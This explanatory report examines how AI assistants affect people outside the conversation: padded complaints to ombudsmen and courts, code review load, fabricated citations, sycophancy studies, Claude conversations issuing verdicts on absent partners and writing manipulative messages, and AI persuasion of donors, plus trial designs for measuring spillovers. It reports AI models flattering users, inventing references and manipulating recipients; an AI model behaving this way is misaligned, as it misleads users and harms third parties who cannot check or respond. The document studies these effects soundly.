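| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | 228,600 new complaints expected this year, 15% more than budgeted | AI contributed to about a third of replies in a small sample |
| South Africa's National Financial Ombud | 4,174 new cases a month in 2025, up 16% | Complaints of 150 to 200 pages |

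The recorded numbers include all submissions, whether people or AI wrote them. The impressions are about AI, but they mostly come from people who weren't counting. The figure for council complaints is from Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers. She would know what her members are seeing, but lawyers tend to get the difficult complaints, so ordinary ones may have increased less in number. The figure for emails to MPs comes from one caseworker in one office.

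In its response to a review, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimates that AI had probably contributed to 35% of consumers' replies to its first assessment of their case. The estimate is based on a small sample and relies on judgment. It covers only people who replied to an assessment, and those who disagree with one may write more than most.

The number of complaints can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported 46,300 new complaints from July to September 2025, down from 73,700 a year earlier, because it had begun charging professional representatives to bring cases. The total fell by more than a third while AI use was spreading. The ombudsman attributes this year's rise partly to AI and partly to the cost of living.

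The same caution applies in South Africa. Fraud complaints to the ombud almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to The Citizen's *Fraud complaints at the banking ombud nearly double in a year*, and it closed 3,651 fraud cases in 2025. If it received about that many, fraud would account for roughly 1,800 of the 7,000 or so additional cases a year. The ombud closed about 2,850 cases a month in 2025, only slightly more than the roughly 2,800 a month in 2024. Long complaints that take more time to handle could explain why closures rose so little, but so could more complicated fraud cases.

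In The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*, Reana Steyn, who heads South Africa's financial ombud, says her staff used to read a paragraph and decide whether to investigate. Now they may have to check 150 pages of legal references, some to cases that don't exist. Complainants answer the ombud's reply with another long document, and financial firms have started using AI to write their side too. Asked how many complainants had improved their chances by using AI, Steyn said "none, as far as I am aware," according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*.

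Her answer is probably sincere but too pessimistic. A short, accurate complaint written with an AI assistant doesn't look AI-written, so she would have no reason to count it. The same bias affects anyone who judges AI by the letters they recognize as AI-written.

To collect such reports systematically, Schmitz and colleagues used language models to help search for surges in demand across 2,288 services in 12 countries. They kept 84 cases in which demand had changed, AI could plausibly have caused the change, and an official or a reputable source blamed AI. Almost 90% of these cases involved longer or more complicated submissions, 60% involved a greater number of submissions, and half involved both. In Germany, for instance, some social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and a few submissions ran to over 4,000 pages.

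The reports come from so many places and kinds of service that they are unlikely to all be mistaken. But the collection includes only services where somebody had already blamed AI, so it can't show how common such surges are. Some of the increases also began before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* likewise quotes the UK's financial ombudsman as saying that AI-written submissions are "not yet a major operational issue" for the sector.

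Some of the padding comes from paid representatives. Which? also describes solicitors and claims management companies that charge consumers to represent them, then use AI to send the ombudsman's caseworker more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page decision.

The longer submissions also affect people who haven't sent any. Councils get no extra money when complaints rise, so staff who read a 20-page letter have less time for other work. One MP's office in Scotland has stopped replying to automated email campaigns to keep up with constituents' individual cases. Someone who cares about a campaign and sends its automated email now gets no reply, partly because other people's letters take longer to read.

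Officials have told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information, that AI-assisted requests can be long and repetitive, and that it can be hard to tell what information the requester wants. According to the ICO's May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, such requests remain valid even when they misquote the law. An authority may ask the requester to clarify, and it may refuse a request that is excessively burdensome or part of an organized campaign. The guidance also warns that an AI assistant may ask for more than the requester wants, so the requester waits longer while the official searches for records that nobody needs.

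### Work that people had a right to ask for

Not all of the extra reading is harm, because reading legitimate complaints is part of a caseworker's job. Many people had good claims but lacked the money for a lawyer, the time to write, or the confidence to challenge an official in writing. An article in Local Government Lawyer observes that someone can have a legitimate grievance and still struggle to put it into a written complaint.

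The difficulty of claiming also saved governments money that they arguably owed. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate complicated procedures, or keep them on purpose, because the procedures stop people from claiming. Britain's welfare department bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If an AI assistant led everyone who qualified for a benefit to apply, the department would face a shortfall, but only because it had budgeted for some of them not to claim.

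The federal court data give this argument some support. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were about three dismissals for every settlement in both periods, so the new cases don't seem to have been much worse than the old ones. Defendants sometimes settle weak claims because fighting them would cost more, and settling becomes more tempting when an opponent can produce new motions for free. But it would be surprising if none of the roughly 500 additional settlements a quarter went to people with a real grievance.

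It is less clear that the poorest have gained most. Plaintiffs who can't afford the federal filing fee can ask the court to waive it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew, and if those rates apply to all of them, the number with a waiver rose by about 31%. That would mean more poor people are suing without a lawyer, but the number of better-off people doing so has grown faster.

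Cohen-Sasson also distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy. An assistant may get someone into court without getting them any money. Some people still value having an official consider their complaint, even if a judge then dismisses it, and research on how people experience courts suggests that being heard matters to them apart from the result. Filing data can't show how many hours of a judge's time that is worth when others are waiting, because the answer depends on values.

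Some of the extra work neither helps people with valid complaints nor is necessary for helping them. A hypothetical office shows how to separate this work from the rest. It used to receive 100 complaints a month, 40 of them valid, and spent 30 minutes reading each one. It now receives 160, 64 of them valid, and spends 50 minutes on each because they are longer. Its monthly reading time has risen from 3,000 minutes to 8,000.

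| Source of the extra 5,000 minutes | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| More valid complaints | 24 × 30 | 720 |
| More invalid complaints | 36 × 30 | 1,080 |
| Padding in all complaints | 160 × 20 | 3,200 |

Defenders of wider access can fully justify the work in the first row. They also have a good case for much of the second, since caseworkers can't tell which complaints are invalid until they have read them, and turning away the 36 invalid complaints would have meant turning away some of the 24 valid ones. They can't justify the third row, because padding delays people with valid complaints, including those who sent it, and an assistant could leave it out without discouraging anyone from complaining.

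No institution in the table of recorded numbers has published this breakdown, which would require a sample of complaints from before and after ChatGPT, with the outcome and handling time of each. Without it, an ombudsman whose caseload has grown by 15% doesn't know whether people have become better at claiming what they are due or worse at stating their complaints concisely. The difference matters because fees would deter some of the 24 as well as the 36, whereas a length limit would mainly reduce padding.

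Extra requests can also help people who didn't make them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* describes how its freedom of information website publishes every request, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask it. Ten near-identical complaints about missed bin collections each need a reply, but together they are also good evidence that a route needs changing.

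### Manuscripts, code and reports

The argument from access is weaker when writers have no right to have their work read. Magazine editors face the same imbalance between writing and reading, but they can stop accepting submissions. Shah and Levy recount that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so in February 2023, after submissions rose to five times their usual number. Its editor, Neil Clarke, complained that "we can't hear the people we're trying to listen to." While submissions were closed, writers who had never used an assistant couldn't send in stories either.

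Computer code also needs readers, because another programmer usually reviews a change for mistakes before a team adds it to its program. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and one to review, and the members of a team take turns at both. Each has 35 hours a week, so each can write and review five changes. An assistant then cuts the writing to two hours, but reviewing takes an hour and a half because the author can no longer explain every line. Each change now takes three and a half hours instead of seven, so the team produces twice as much, not three times as much as writing time alone would suggest. Each programmer's weekly reviewing also rises from five hours to 15.

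The gain disappears if a review takes five hours, because the reviewer then spends the four hours that the author saved. This could happen if the reviewer had to work out from scratch what the code does, or if a mistake got past review and someone had to find it later. A company can at least notice this, since it pays both the author and the reviewer.

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change and volunteers decide whether to accept it, so the people who write changes often have little to do with those who review them. If strangers send a project 20 changes a month and each takes an hour to review, the volunteers spend 20 hours reviewing. If AI assistants triple the number of changes and each takes an hour and a half, the volunteers spend 90. Measures of the strangers' productivity would show more code written in less time. Scientific journals have a similar problem, because the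 researchers who review manuscripts are usually unpaid and don't choose how many arrive.

Internal company reports fall between these cases. If an assistant saves the author an hour by producing a longer report, and eight colleagues each need ten more minutes to find the point, the company has lost a net 20 minutes of working time. But the colleagues can complain to the author, so padding will probably cause less trouble in a company than in a public office.

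Maintainers who can't keep up may do what Clarkesworld did and stop accepting changes from people they don't know. Some of the harm then falls on careful beginners, who write their own code and have no other way to become known.

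## What happens to people outside the conversation when the answer is false or one-sided?

A friend who hears an AI assistant's answer second-hand often doesn't know there is anything to check, unlike caseworkers and code reviewers, who know that checking what they receive is part of their job.

### How one wrong answer reaches other people

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her town's tap water is safe to drink after a flood. The assistant wrongly answers that it is, and she repeats this in a neighborhood chat group. The number of people such mistakes mislead depends on four quantities:

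- e, the share of answers that are false
- b, the chance that the user believes a false answer
- s, the chance that a user who believes it passes it on
- n, the average number of people who believe it each time a user passes it on

On average, each answer misleads e · b users and e · b · s · n third parties. The table shows the totals for 100,000 answers of two kinds, using invented numbers.

| | Recipe questions | Water questions |
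|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are false (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the user believes a false answer (b) | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the user passes it on (s) | 2% | 25% |
| People who believe it each time (n) | 2 | 20 |
| Users misled | 4,000 | 800 |
| Third parties misled | 160 | 4,000 |
| Everyone misled | 4,160 | 4,800 |

A developer who counted only misled users would fix the recipes first, because they mislead five times as many users as the water answers do. But the water answers mislead more people when non-users are included, and drinking bad water is worse than eating a flat cake.

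For each misled user, the mistake misleads s · n third parties, which is 0.04 for recipes and 5 for water. This ratio does not depend on the error rate, so even a rare mistake will mislead more third parties than users if people pass the answer on widely enough.

Multiplying averages like this is only a rough guide. False answers may be more surprising than true ones, and people may share them more often. The average audience can also be misleading. If 999 users each convince five friends and one journalist convinces 15,000 readers, the average is 20, but the journalist accounts for three quarters of the people misled. A survey of a few hundred users would probably miss the journalist.

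Listeners can also pass the mistake on. If each person who believes it convinces r others on average, and r is below 1, then n initial believers become n/(1 − r) in total. With r at one half, 20 people become 40. If r is 1 or more, the mistake keeps spreading until there are no new people to convince.

True answers spread the same way. With the table's numbers, the 99,000 correct water answers would reach 396,000 third parties. Whether the neighbors benefit overall depends on what they would have believed otherwise and on how much worse it is to drink unsafe water than to boil safe water.

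### Why the user still reports full benefit

Suppose a man asks whether his mother can take a cold remedy with her blood pressure pills. The assistant wrongly says yes, he tells her, and she feels ill for a week and blames the cold. He rates the answer highly that day and again two weeks later, and his own health hasn't changed. A check of task success could reveal the error if the checker looked up the fact, but it would count as one error whether he had told his mother or a club with 200 members.

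In the shopping experiment described earlier, one chatbot's ratings fell after the experimenters made sure shoppers learned that their purchases were unsuitable. Outside an experiment, people are most likely to discover a mistake when they bear the loss themselves, and the son in this example bears none of it.

Feedback from users of Claude fits this account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users showed signs of regretting something they had done on the assistant's advice, but above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it. The latter users had no complaint because they still believed what the assistant had told them.

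### References to papers that don't exist

Nobody records what people tell their friends, so it is usually hard to see how a false or one-sided answer spreads beyond the user. Scientific references are an exception, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors, and some researchers publish them. The researcher is the user in these cases, and the third parties include reviewers, readers and anyone else who relies on the paper.

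Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models get references wrong, the first step by which such errors could affect other people. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed a reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. They searched four indexes for the titles the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that didn't seem to exist. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Only 14.9% of all responses got every detail right, partly because models often gave the correct first author of a real paper and then made up the co-authors.

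Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the models had no web search, which would probably have helped, and the prompts asked for a complete reference. They also don't measure how often an assistant gets a question about tap water wrong.

A user who doesn't look up an invented reference has little reason to doubt it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports a test in neurocritical care, a hospital specialty where doctors often need evidence quickly. More than a quarter of the references the models generated matched no real publication, and many of these looked just like genuine ones. A doctor who trusts an invented clinical trial may use it to choose a treatment for a patient, who is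 the third party.

Researchers publish some of these references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before a journal has reviewed them, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles. Typing errors and obscure sources have always made some references impossible to match, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT.

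| Collection | Main subjects | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |

The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Most of the affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones. The excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which makes AI the most likely explanation. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate.

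A second audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026, in The Lancet), applied a stricter test to about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found far fewer invented references. It flagged 4,046 in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

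Much of the gap probably comes from the method. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the Lancet audit verified only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that carried an identification number. An invented paper may well have no such number, so the Lancet figure is closer to a minimum. The larger estimate depends on the baseline. Some of the references the Lancet audit flagged could also come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which sell fake research, rather than from AI.

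Both audits show a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the Lancet figures, which show an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Screening before publication catches only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. If both rates applied to the same paper, about two thirds of its invented references would get from submission to publication. The burden of checking is more visible in the courts,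 where a judge or an opponent has a reason to look up a citation.

Some third parties lose credit rather than accurate information. Many invented references name authors who don't exist. When the names did match real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more than the people named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors. A little-known researcher whose paper should have been cited therefore loses a citation without knowing it. Researchers who cite invented papers tend to be inexperienced, and their output has grown faster than that of comparable colleagues, nearly doubling relative to theirs on arXiv.

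The effect on readers is the least certain. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for research, lists a growing number of publications that don't exist but are already cited in other papers. This shows that the errors are spreading, but not how many readers relied on them. An invented reference can also be cited for a true statement, in which case readers waste time looking for it without believing anything false. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common, and harder to detect, for a real paper to be cited for something it doesn't show.

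The method can't be used on conversations, social media posts or news reports, because these have no index to check against and seldom reveal that a claim came from an assistant. In the trial of personal advice described earlier, most people who consulted GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. This loosely indicates how much users trust an assistant, but not how often they would believe or repeat a false statement, so the values of s and n in the water example remain guesses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented content is more common in government reports and journalism than in science, because those fields have weaker checks, but their data cover only science.

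### When the assistant takes the user's side

An answer can be one-sided without containing a false statement. For example, someone who has quarreled with a friend may ask an assistant whether she did anything wrong, and the assistant may simply reassure her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people's willingness to make up after a quarrel.

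Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families, on 11,587 descriptions of things people had done or were considering. For each model, they calculated the share of approvals among the replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

| Source of the descriptions | Number | Human approval | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than human approval |
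| Reddit posts whose authors other members judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a chatbot being 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. But the figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, because the three differences of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and a relative increase can't be calculated from a baseline of 0%. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time on the general questions, not 58%.

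The rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side in about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the 47% does not mean that models encouraged nearly half of all the harmful acts. The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts results from how Cheng and colleagues chose the posts. The comparison shows that the models often contradicted a clear majority, but not how often an ordinary person would have.

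Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether the models' replies influence users. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either approved of or criticized their behavior. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

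| | Imagined dispute, varied style | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People who got approval also trusted the source more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. A user-centered measure taken at the end of the chat would therefore favor the assistant that made an apology less likely. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment. This effect was stronger among people who thought the source was objective.

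When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

Both people in a quarrel may ask an assistant for advice. Suppose two flatmates are both partly at fault, and each apologizes at the rates found in those letters, regardless of what the other does. The chance that neither apologizes is 6% with critical assistants and 25% with approving ones. Both flatmates would probably rate the approving assistant higher, even though each would be less likely to receive an apology because the other had used one too.

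People may not apologize at those rates in real life. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and what they wrote in letters they didn't send. They didn't contact the friends, partners and relatives on the other side of the conflicts, so the experiments don't show how many apologies those people missed out on or how much they minded. The effect on willingness to repair a conflict was also smallest, at about 10%, in the experiment about real conflicts.

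The comparison is also between approval and criticism, with no neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

An apology also isn't always due. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Someone who has put up with a bullying brother for years may be right not to apologize. By the earlier test of what third parties are entitled to, going without that apology wouldn't count as a loss to the brother.

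*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that Science published with the study, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments. A more critical letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, followed in July. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a blog post on the exchange, quotes Meng's objection that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real relationships. Meng also warned that a less flattering assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

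In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, since people treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect an assistant to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They did not settle whether closer acquaintances would agree with the user more or less often than strangers.

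The assistant's effect on the other person in a dispute depends on what the user would have done without it, which is an open question. If she would have asked her best friend, who always takes her side, the assistant may not have made an apology any less likely. If she would have asked a fair-minded colleague or slept on it, the other person may have lost an apology because of the assistant.

The tested models are also old now. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next without disappearing.

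### Verdicts on people who aren't there

The best evidence on what happens outside experiments comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work there, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, which they called disempowerment potential. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

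| Type of distortion | What the assistant does | Moderate or severe cases | Severe cases | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirms doubtful ideas | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,300 | What other people think or feel |
| Value judgments | Decides what is right or who is to blame | About 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 | People in the user's life |
| Actions | Makes decisions or writes messages for the user | About 1 in 114 | 1 in 6,000 | Personal relationships |

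All three types most often concerned other people. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development. The assistant sometimes labeled an absent partner "toxic" or "narcissistic," assigned percentages of blame, or told the user to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them.

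Some of the verdicts may have been right. A user who describes a violent partner may be safer if the assistant tells her to leave, and the partner isn't entitled to have her stay. But the assistant hears only her account, and the partner has no chance to correct it.

When the assistant took over the user's actions, it most often wrote complete messages for the user to send. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and advised how many hours to wait before replying. The users seemed to send the messages with little or no change. The recipient thinks such messages show what the sender is like, and may decide on that basis whether to begin a relationship. Like the employers reading cover letters, the recipient can no longer learn much about the sender from them. The recipient may also have a stronger complaint than the employers,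 because some of the advice involved psychological manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have taken a step that didn't reflect their own values. Some had ended relationships or sent angry messages to relatives and former partners. Others had sent messages the assistant wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, the second rate alone would mean 18,000 such conversations daily. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message don't return to tell the assistant.

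These rates don't measure harm to third parties, because the study defines disempowerment from the user's side. A man who wants to humiliate his former wife and sends her the cruel message he intended has acted on his own values, so by the study's definition he isn't disempowered, even if she is badly hurt. The first stage of the analysis also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study leaves out some of the cases that were probably worst for other people. It also includes cases that affected only the user.

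Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions again received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts and found that choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Its developers had trained it to reward honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, but it did little to discourage an assistant from giving verdicts.

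### When the user's goal is to change someone's mind

A fundraiser, salesperson or campaigner may ask an AI for help because they want to influence a third party. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

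A charity that used an AI to persuade donors would measure the AI's benefit by the money raised. Suppose a canvasser persuades a donor to give $10 and the AI persuades the same donor to give $30. The extra $20 is a transfer from the donor to the charity, and a donor who learned something true about a good cause may be glad to have given it. Another donor may regret it, or take the $20 from what she had planned to give to a different charity, which would not know it had lost the money. If the AI persuaded her with an invented statistic, it deceived her, but the charity would still record a $30 donation.

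## How can effects on third parties be measured?

A company can survey its AI assistant's users whenever it likes, but it usually has no contact with third parties such as donors, caseworkers and rejected applicants. Also, when helping one person changes how well others do, even a properly randomized trial can give wrong results, including about the users.

### What the usual trial assumes

To test a new kind of help, researchers usually give it to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves later. Because the halves were chosen by chance, they should be alike in other ways, so any difference between them should come from the help. This only works if the people without help do as well as they would have if nobody had been helped, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. The assumption holds for a blood pressure pill, since one patient's pill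 doesn't change another's blood pressure. It fails for a flu vaccine, which also protects the neighbors of people who get it, and it fails when people compete.

Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and 60 jobs, and a random half of the jobseekers get an AI assistant to help them apply. Of the 100 with the assistant, 36 find work, and of the 100 without it, 24 do. The usual comparison, between these two groups, gives a benefit of 12 percentage points. But in similar towns where nobody has the assistant, 30% find work. Compared with those towns, people with the assistant did only 6 points better and the others did 6 points worse, so the assistant did not change the total number who found work.

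Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, use a notation that keeps these numbers apart. Let p be the saturation, meaning the share of people in a town who have the help. Y(1, p) is the average outcome of the people with help in such a town, and Y(0, p) is the average outcome of those without it. Y(0, 0) is the average in a town where nobody has it. Then

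direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)

spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

total effect = p × direct effect + (1 − p) × spillover effect

In the town, p is one half, the direct effect is 6 points, the spillover effect is −6 and the total is zero. The usual comparison is Y(1, p) − Y(0, p), which equals the direct effect minus the spillover effect. Any loss to the people without help therefore makes the help look better. (Some researchers use "direct effect" for the 12-point gap, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing two studies.)

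The notation assumes that average outcomes depend on how many people have AI help, not on which people have it. That is reasonable for strangers applying for the same jobs, but less so in an office where the only person with an AI assistant is the manager whose memos everyone has to read.

A 12-point gap fits very different situations:

| What happens in the town | With help, find work | Without help, find work | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect |
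|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of filled jobs is fixed | 36% | 24% | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Better applications fill some jobs that would have stayed empty | 39% | 27% | +9 | −3 | +3 |
| The help affects nobody else | 42% | 30% | +12 | 0 | +6 |
| Employers ignore unpolished applications and leave some jobs empty | 30% | 18% | 0 | −12 | −6 |

A trial inside one town can't tell these apart, however many people take part, because it never observes the 30%.

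### Designs that recover all three effects

The simplest way to capture effects on third parties is to randomize whole towns. If every jobseeker in 20 towns gets the assistant and nobody in 20 others does, comparing the two sets of towns gives the total effect of everyone having it. *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021) describes how to design experiments for choosing between policies that treat everybody the same, such as whether a company should switch on a feature for all its users. But towns where everyone has the assistant contain nobody without it, so the comparison can't show who gained at whose expense.

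Researchers can measure all three effects at a saturation of 50% by giving the assistant to half the jobseekers in some towns and to nobody in others. To find out how the effects change as more people get the assistant, they can run two lotteries. The first assigns each town a saturation, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and the second picks which people in the town get the assistant. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022) point out in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* that these saturation designs include the usual trial and the trial of whole towns as special cases.

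Suppose the town always has 60 jobs, and a jobseeker with the assistant is always one and a half times as likely to get one as a jobseeker without it. A saturation trial would then find the following:

| Share with the assistant | With it, find work | Without it, find work | Gap | Direct effect | Spillover effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 45% | 30% | 15 | +15 | 0 |
| 25% | 40% | 26.7% | 13.3 | +10 | −3.3 |
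| 50% | 36% | 24% | 12 | +6 | −6 |
| 75% | 32.7% | 21.8% | 10.9 | +2.7 | −8.2 |
| Everybody | 30% | – | – | 0 | – |

The gap between people with and without the assistant shrinks slowly, from 15 points to about 11, while the gain to the people who have it falls from 15 to less than 3. A developer that tested the assistant on its first few users would correctly measure a gain of 15 points, but that gain would disappear once everyone had the assistant.

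These designs need many people. Baird and colleagues show that experiments that better measure how effects change with saturation measure the average effect less precisely. Towns also differ for reasons unrelated to the trial, so 200 people in one town provide less information than 200 scattered across the country. If differences between towns account for just 2% of the variation in outcomes, the standard formula divides the sample by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so the 200 people count as about 40 in comparisons between towns. Cai and colleagues show that varying the saturation has no advantage when nobody's help affects anyone else, so it is only useful where there's a reason to expect spillovers.

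Researchers also have to calculate saturation as the share of the whole local population offered the treatment, not the share of the sample. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighborhood and offered the treatment to 80% of the sample. Only 20% of the neighborhood got an offer, so the researchers could have mistaken the effect of offering the treatment to 20% of households for the effect of offering it to 80%. An AI trial that recruits a tenth of a town's jobseekers would have the same problem, since it could offer the tool to at most a tenth of them.

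Researchers can't compare separate towns in an online marketplace, but they can randomize both sides of the market. On a freelance site, for example, they could randomly choose which applicants get an AI tool for writing cover letters and, separately, which job posts accept letters written with it.

| | Post accepts letters written with the tool | Post has the tool switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant has the tool | Letter with AI help | Letter without help |
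| Applicant doesn't have the tool | Letter without help, competing with AI-written ones | Letter without help, competing with others like it |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row shows what the tool does to rivals who don't have it. Comparing employers' results across the two columns shows whether they make better hires when letters come with AI help. One weakness, shared with Wiles and Horton's job-post experiment, is that applicants with the tool may send extra letters to the posts that accept them and neglect the others.

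When only a few known people affect each other, researchers can randomize small groups. In the chip-trading game described earlier, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned a kind of AI help to each group of three players and recorded every player's winnings.

### Job counseling in France

The best model for studying AI help with job applications is a trial of human help. In 2007, the French Ministry of Labor began paying private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Each participant had a caseworker who met them about once a week, looked for openings and reviewed their search plans. The agencies earned up to €2,100 per participant, most of it only if the participant found a job lasting at least six months and was still employed six months later. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues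 (2012) examined whether participants were simply taking jobs that other people would have got.

They divided 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. In each group, a lottery assigned each area a different saturation: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A second lottery then chose which eligible graduates in each area would be offered counseling. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and had not reported having a job when the lottery took place. A stable job in the table means a permanent contract or one of at least six months.

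| Difference after eight months, in percentage points | Any stable job | Fixed-term contract of six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Offered counseling, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Not offered it, compared with areas where nobody was | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Offered it, compared with areas where nobody was | +0.4 | +1.0 |

An ordinary trial would have reported the top row. The bottom row, the direct effect, is too small to distinguish from zero. Only about 35% of the people who got an offer took it up. The rest faced the same stronger competition as people without an offer, and their losses canceled much of the participants' gain. The same could happen if a company offers an AI assistant to all its customers and only a third of them use it.

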